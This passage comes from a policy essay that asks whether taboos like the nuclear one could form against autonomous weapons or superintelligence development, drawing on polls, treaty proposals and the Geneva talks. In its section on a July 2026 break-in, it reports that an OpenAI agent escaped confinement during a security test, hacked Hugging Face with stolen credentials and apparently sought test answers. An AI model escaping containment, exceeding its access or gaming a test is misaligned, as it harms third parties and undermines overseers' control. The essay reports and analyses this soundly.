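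The dignity argument, however, is a suitable basis for a taboo, because a taboo has to hold even when using the weapon would kill fewer people. The nuclear taboo Tannenwald describes also rules out using a small nuclear weapon in open desert, where it might kill fewer people than conventional bombs. A taboo on autonomous weapons would depend on whether enough people feel it strongly enough to accept its drawbacks.

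### What people say about autonomous weapons

There is little polling, and it is old. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013 and 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI in 2018, but they give no sample sizes or question wording. The campaign publicized a global poll in 2019 that put opposition at 61 percent. Opposing a weapon in the abstract is easy, and these figures do not show how many people would still object if the weapons spared civilians or their own country's soldiers.

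Allison and colleagues used a better design to study attitudes toward other weapons. In January 2023, they showed 1,046 American adults ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. They randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths to separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects. Respondents rated each strike on a five-point scale.

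| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional weapon | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapon | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapon | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapon | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
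| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent | +0.18 |

The cyber result is too small to distinguish from zero, but the others are not. Americans in this experiment disliked nuclear weapons even when the expected deaths were the same. Even when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76 percent chose the alternative. Fear of retaliation probably does not explain the ranking, since about 87 percent expected a significant Chinese counterattack whether the weapon was conventional or chemical. These results support a taboo more strongly than those in *Atomic Aversion*, although respondents were not asked to sacrifice American troops.

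So people do seem to judge weapons by category, as the case for a taboo requires. But Allison and colleagues left autonomous weapons to future research, and their other results are not very encouraging for the campaign against them. A 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions after a campaign modelled on the one against landmines, yet less than a third of respondents strongly supported a ban, compared with more than two-thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This may be partly because the United States never joined the treaty.

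The same researchers write in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an August 2026 Irregular Warfare Initiative article for a general audience, that people are more comfortable with force that seems precise and limited. Manufacturers advertise autonomous weapons as precise. If people believe them, they might rank autonomous weapons closer to cyber attacks than to poison gas, though only an experiment could show whether they would.

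### Norms that armies make by using weapons

Bode and Huelss think that norms come from military practice as well as from treaties and public debate. When armed forces design, test, train with and operate weapons, they set standards of what is efficient and suitable, which Bode and Huelss call procedural norms. Over time, the suitable way of using force can become the legitimate way. Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making" because no one has to argue for the new standard in public.

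Bode and Huelss's main case is air defence. The American Aegis system has four modes. In the most restrictive, a human operator controls decisions about lethal force. Another lets the system fire defensively by itself if the operators are incapacitated. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, and some have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Bode and Huelss argue that these disasters usually come from the way people and machines work together, but that investigators tend to blame the operator. The systems stay in service, and weak human control comes to seem normal.

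In Tannenwald's account, repeated non-use of nuclear weapons became an obligation. With autonomous weapons the process runs the other way, because each engagement that passes without an outcry makes the next one look more routine. The bomb's early history also helped the taboo, since it was used twice in one week and not used in war again, while autonomous functions entered service gradually and have stayed in use.

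Bode and Huelss may be using the word "norm" too broadly, to cover both what armies normally do and what people think is right. The two can differ for a long time, as when armies laid mines for decades before governments banned them. Existing practice makes a prohibition harder to establish, but not impossible.

Bode and Huelss list weapons in operation that have automated or autonomous targeting functions, including South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun and two loitering munitions, Israel's Harpy and Turkey's Kargu-2, which circle an area until they find something to attack. They stress that such systems can often run with a human in charge, so the list shows what the weapons can do, not how often they attack on their own. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok 2026), Bode says that armed forces have used AI-enabled systems much more in recent years, and she points to Ukraine and the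 war involving Iran. She does not cite a specific attack in which no human approved the target. Such attacks would be hard to document for the same reason they are hard to stigmatize.

### Ten seconds of human control

Many of the systems Bode studies present a target to a human supervisor, who approves or rejects it. The supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds, which Bode says is hardly enough to check the target independently. She asks whether the supervisor is exercising control or rubber-stamping the machine's output.

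A ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave these systems legal if a button press counts as human intervention. It might even protect them, since Tannenwald's permissive effect suggests that once the stigma attaches to the prohibited weapon, a commander could defend an AI-selected strike by pointing out that a person approved it. This is an inference from her work and Bode's, and neither makes the argument about a treaty on autonomous weapons. But Bode does say that China's proposed prohibitions were so narrow that they left out much of what armed forces already do.

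The requirement of meaningful human control that Rosert and Sauer propose could close the gap if it specified what the supervisor must know and how much time she must have. Bode would start at the design stage, by making sure that operators can understand and question the system's output. Bode and Huelss doubt that anyone can define a clear threshold for sufficient control, so the rule that best fits the problem may also lack a bright line.

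### The Geneva negotiations

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members traditionally decide by consensus. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the November 2026 review conference. On November 18 the ICRC urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

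Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, but they did not get a mandate for one. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, an all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21 without overcoming Russia's objections. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), writing from the University of Lausanne, describes the same result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

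Great-power rivalry helped the nuclear taboo because the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a ban on nuclear weapons. No major power seems to see a similar advantage in a broad ban on autonomous weapons, so rivalry has not helped the campaign against them. Bode says that China has tried to preserve its freedom to develop these weapons, and that the United States, which was somewhat open to voluntary principles under Biden, has turned back towards deregulation.

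Supporters of a treaty have two ways around a veto. Rosert and Sauer note that the convention does not strictly require consensus, so its members could try to vote. A group of states could also leave and negotiate elsewhere, as Canada's group did over landmines. Bode et al. (2023) think this could produce legal norms if some state or group took the lead. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave, because only 30 states backed a ban and no government was championing it. They put the critical mass at about a third of all states, including influential ones. The campaign counts 98 states, about half of the total, as supporting a binding instrument, though not necessarily a ban, and a group of seven governments is now willing to lead.

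Such a treaty would have to influence Russia and the United States from outside, through stigma. Stigma worked to some extent with landmines, but landmines were easier for armies to give up than weapons that keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links.

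## A taboo on developing dangerous AI, and whether its preconditions exist

A ban on autonomous weapons would still let companies and governments build the most capable AI they can. Some people think building it is the dangerous part, and they want to prohibit dangerous AI development. By this they usually mean developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

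### Proposals to forbid building it

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) appeals to the nuclear taboo by name and cites Tannenwald's 2005 article. He suggests that a global treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could stigmatize governments that seek strategic advantage from especially dangerous kinds of AI development. He thinks this has merit in theory but would be hard in practice, because governments would first have to agree on which dangers matter most. He also doubts that stigma would be enough by itself, since AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons, and he would back it up with chip tracking and licensing.

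Other proposals draw on nuclear history but not on the taboo. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the taboo Tannenwald describes makes no exception for safer bombs.

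In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95 percent includes anyone who would accept a regulated race. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. This shows that they believe the technology is unsafe, but not yet that they believe building it is wrong.

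Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the statement and then went further in a 2026 RUSI commentary, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then form a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. This resembles another of McNamara's suggestions, that one power could restrain itself first and persuade others to reciprocate. Browne compares the threat to nuclear war in scale, but he does not invoke the taboo.

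The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Members would ban large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. They would also restrict research into better algorithms and move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into facilities open to inspectors. A state that kept going would face sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of its AI projects. The preamble follows that of the NPT, and other provisions draw on treaties that limited missiles and nuclear tests. The plan depends on inspection and enforcement, so it could in principle work on governments that felt no revulsion towards dangerous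 AI.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expects a taboo to come from public revulsion instead. In 2023 he predicted that ordinary AI products would take people's jobs, disgust them with sexual chatbots and help criminals commit violence, until the public saw AI research as evil. Talented people would then leave the field, investors and suppliers would avoid it, and acquaintances would report anyone who continued the research. He thinks global regulation of AI is probably impossible without such a stigma, and he points out that bans on chemical weapons and human cloning followed moral outrage.

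This theory of stigmatization differs from Tannenwald's because the nuclear taboo is against using the weapons, and it did not make outcasts of the physicists who kept designing warheads. Outrage over chatbots could also fail to stop the research that could lead to superintelligence, since a company might withdraw the offending product and continue that research. Miller himself is unsure whether people can organize moral disapproval on a global scale.

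### Possession and use

The nuclear taboo allows states to own nuclear weapons, whereas these proposals forbid building a technology. An AI norm that copied the nuclear taboo exactly would allow a company to build and keep superintelligence as long as the company did not use it first, though it is unclear what "first use" of superintelligence would mean.

McNamara gets around this by applying the term "the nuclear taboo" to the stigma on governments that consider operating outside the NPT. He cites Tannenwald's article, but it is about the use of nuclear weapons. The norm against acquiring them is separate, and it applies unequally, because the NPT lets the recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons in return for a promise to disarm eventually.

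The norms against using and building nuclear weapons may reinforce each other. A weapon is worth less to a government that cannot imagine using it, which may be part of the reason Sweden and Switzerland never built nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would not lose its appeal in this way, because companies and governments want it for everyday purposes as well as for war.

The norm against acquisition also has a weaker record. As Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after belonging to it. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a respectable result for nuclear weapons, but the same number would be disastrous for superintelligence if, as Scher and colleagues think, a single one built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

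In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) propose norms about behaviour that would mostly leave development alone. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restrained dangerous naval manoeuvres without limiting ships. Another is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. They suggest that the United States and China make a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Such a norm would resemble the nuclear taboo much more closely than a ban on development would.

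Browne argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could copy and improve itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If he is right, there may be no safe period in which someone possesses the system but has not yet used it. Whether a norm should prohibit use or development depends largely on this point. If AI remains a tool, rules about use may be enough, and they have the better precedent. If building it is itself dangerous, the taboos on chemical and biological weapons are closer models, since McNamara says they cover further development as well as use.

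### Conditions that critics say are missing

Even a norm with the right target might not form. Critics of the nuclear analogy have pointed to features of the nuclear case that AI lacks. Klyman and Piliero identify most of these and McNamara some others, though they are writing about arms control in general. Tannenwald describes how one taboo developed but does not list requirements for others. Another norm might develop differently, so a missing feature is a reason to doubt that a norm against dangerous AI will form, but does not prove that it cannot.

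Nuclear technology has a line between civilian and military uses. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, so inspectors can permit the reactor and forbid those materials. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Supporters of a prohibition reply that it would cover superintelligence and leave useful tools alone. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for self-driving cars and medical technology, and would let people keep using existing models. This answers the objection that a ban would throw away all the benefits of AI, but it doesn't remove the incentive to break the ban. Companies that profit from today's general models expect to profit more from better ones, whereas nobody made money by coming closer to dropping an atomic bomb.

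Another difference is that governments built and guarded nuclear weapons, whereas firms develop most notable AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and only two from governments. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall it. But the number of actors who would have to follow a norm may be manageable. Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power for building AI models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced research.

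Companies may be easier to shame than armies, since they need customers, investors and staff who can quit. Some of their leaders already want the option of slowing down. In a statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence ask the American government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wanting that option is far from thinking the work is wrong, but Tannenwald credits Truman with helping to start the nuclear taboo even though he did not think it was wrong to build bombs.

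Norms also take time to form. McNamara notes that about 25 years passed between the arrival of nuclear weapons and the NPT, and AI is changing much faster than that. Tannenwald's history is somewhat more encouraging, since officials were already talking about a taboo within a decade of Hiroshima.

However, one of her pathways was repeated non-use, which has no clear counterpart here. Non-use in Korea and Vietnam looked like restraint because the United States plainly had the bomb. Nobody has built superintelligence, and outsiders cannot tell whether developers have held back or have been unable to build it, so any restraint is unlikely to become a custom. A company could set a visible precedent by announcing that it had the means for a particular training run and had decided against it, but its competitors would have to believe it.

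### A training run just over the limit

Scher and colleagues' draft is specific enough for readers to judge whether a limit on AI training could be as clear a line as a nuclear explosion. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

Suppose a company has 1,600 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,600 would need 7.3 days. If the company lets the run continue for 18 hours after reaching this limit, it exceeds the limit by about 10 percent.

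If a company trained an illegal model, the public would probably not see anything happen, and the model would probably be only a little better than a legal one. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether states could find even a data centre with 1,000 chips, so they propose requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Inspectors might well catch the company, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors' account.

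Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations is also unlikely to horrify anyone. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, including DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would therefore forbid making models like those many people already use. The limit might also have to change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in two years would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, and the treaty's technical body might have to lower the limit.

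Their precedent for a numerical limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It is a good precedent for a treaty but a poor one for a taboo, because few people would have thought a 160-kiloton test morally worse than a 140-kiloton one. The nuclear taboo prohibits any use of nuclear weapons, so people can recognize a violation without measuring the yield.

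A limit on capability would carry more moral weight than a limit on computation. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and most people would presumably agree that nobody should build that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might exceed the limit without knowing. Inspectors can measure computation, but the public has little reason to care about the amount used.

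The best reply is that people had to construct the line between nuclear and conventional weapons too, over the objections of men like Dulles. Advocates of a ban on AI development could try to attach the stigma to secrecy, since a hidden data centre is easier to grasp than a numerical limit on training. The draft already moves in this direction by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Still, opponents of superintelligence would have to make the line visible as well as persuade people that it matters, whereas nuclear weapons were already visibly different from other weapons.

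### The break-in at Hugging Face

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. But most Americans approved of the atomic bombings at first, so a catastrophe does not produce a taboo by itself. A catastrophe may still be necessary, since the campaigners of the 1950s could point to two ruined cities. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that a prohibition can come before any victims. Scher and colleagues cite it for this reason, but acknowledge that a ban on superintelligence would also have to prevent testing and accidental creation, which the laser ban does not try to do.

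An event in July 2026 provides a limited test of whether a warning short of catastrophe can produce stigma. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped confinement during a security test, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

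About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the incident over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets. The damage was small, but the incident supports Browne on one point, because it happened during testing and so a norm that covered only the deliberate use of AI would not have applied.

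American politicians reacted quickly. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and two days later *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill had bipartisan support and would also make leading firms build the shutdown switch (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In September, lawmakers demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treats as an unusual case of cooperation.

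The agreement had limits. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley said AI companies should be liable for damage: "if you break it, you pay for it." His call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

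On November 16, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices. He wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

These responses mostly treat the break-in as negligence. A kill switch lets companies keep building, and liability makes them pay for damage without forbidding the work that causes it. California comes closest to stigmatizing development by calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, but its complaint is about missing safeguards, not about building the models.

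OpenAI published technical reports, isolated its tests more tightly and added monitoring. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A company facing a lawsuit might say this whatever its staff believed. Still, the defence makes sense only if people regard losing control of an AI system as a common engineering problem. A government that had just used a nuclear weapon would be unlikely to defend itself by saying that its rivals had the same problem.

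The case also shows how much outsiders depend on developers to learn about violations. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Public opinion is harder to connect to the break-in. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, and that 59 percent wanted strict regulation. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But worries about jobs could explain much of this, and many Americans were already wary before the break-in. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has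 broad support*, a survey from the summer of 2025, found that 67 percent favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place.

The message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that worked with all of them. The message starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the break-in, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups cannot show how many people would respond this way, but the result suggests that campaigners could use the break-in much as an earlier generation used fallout. However, the message is a call for "safety guardrails", not a prohibition.
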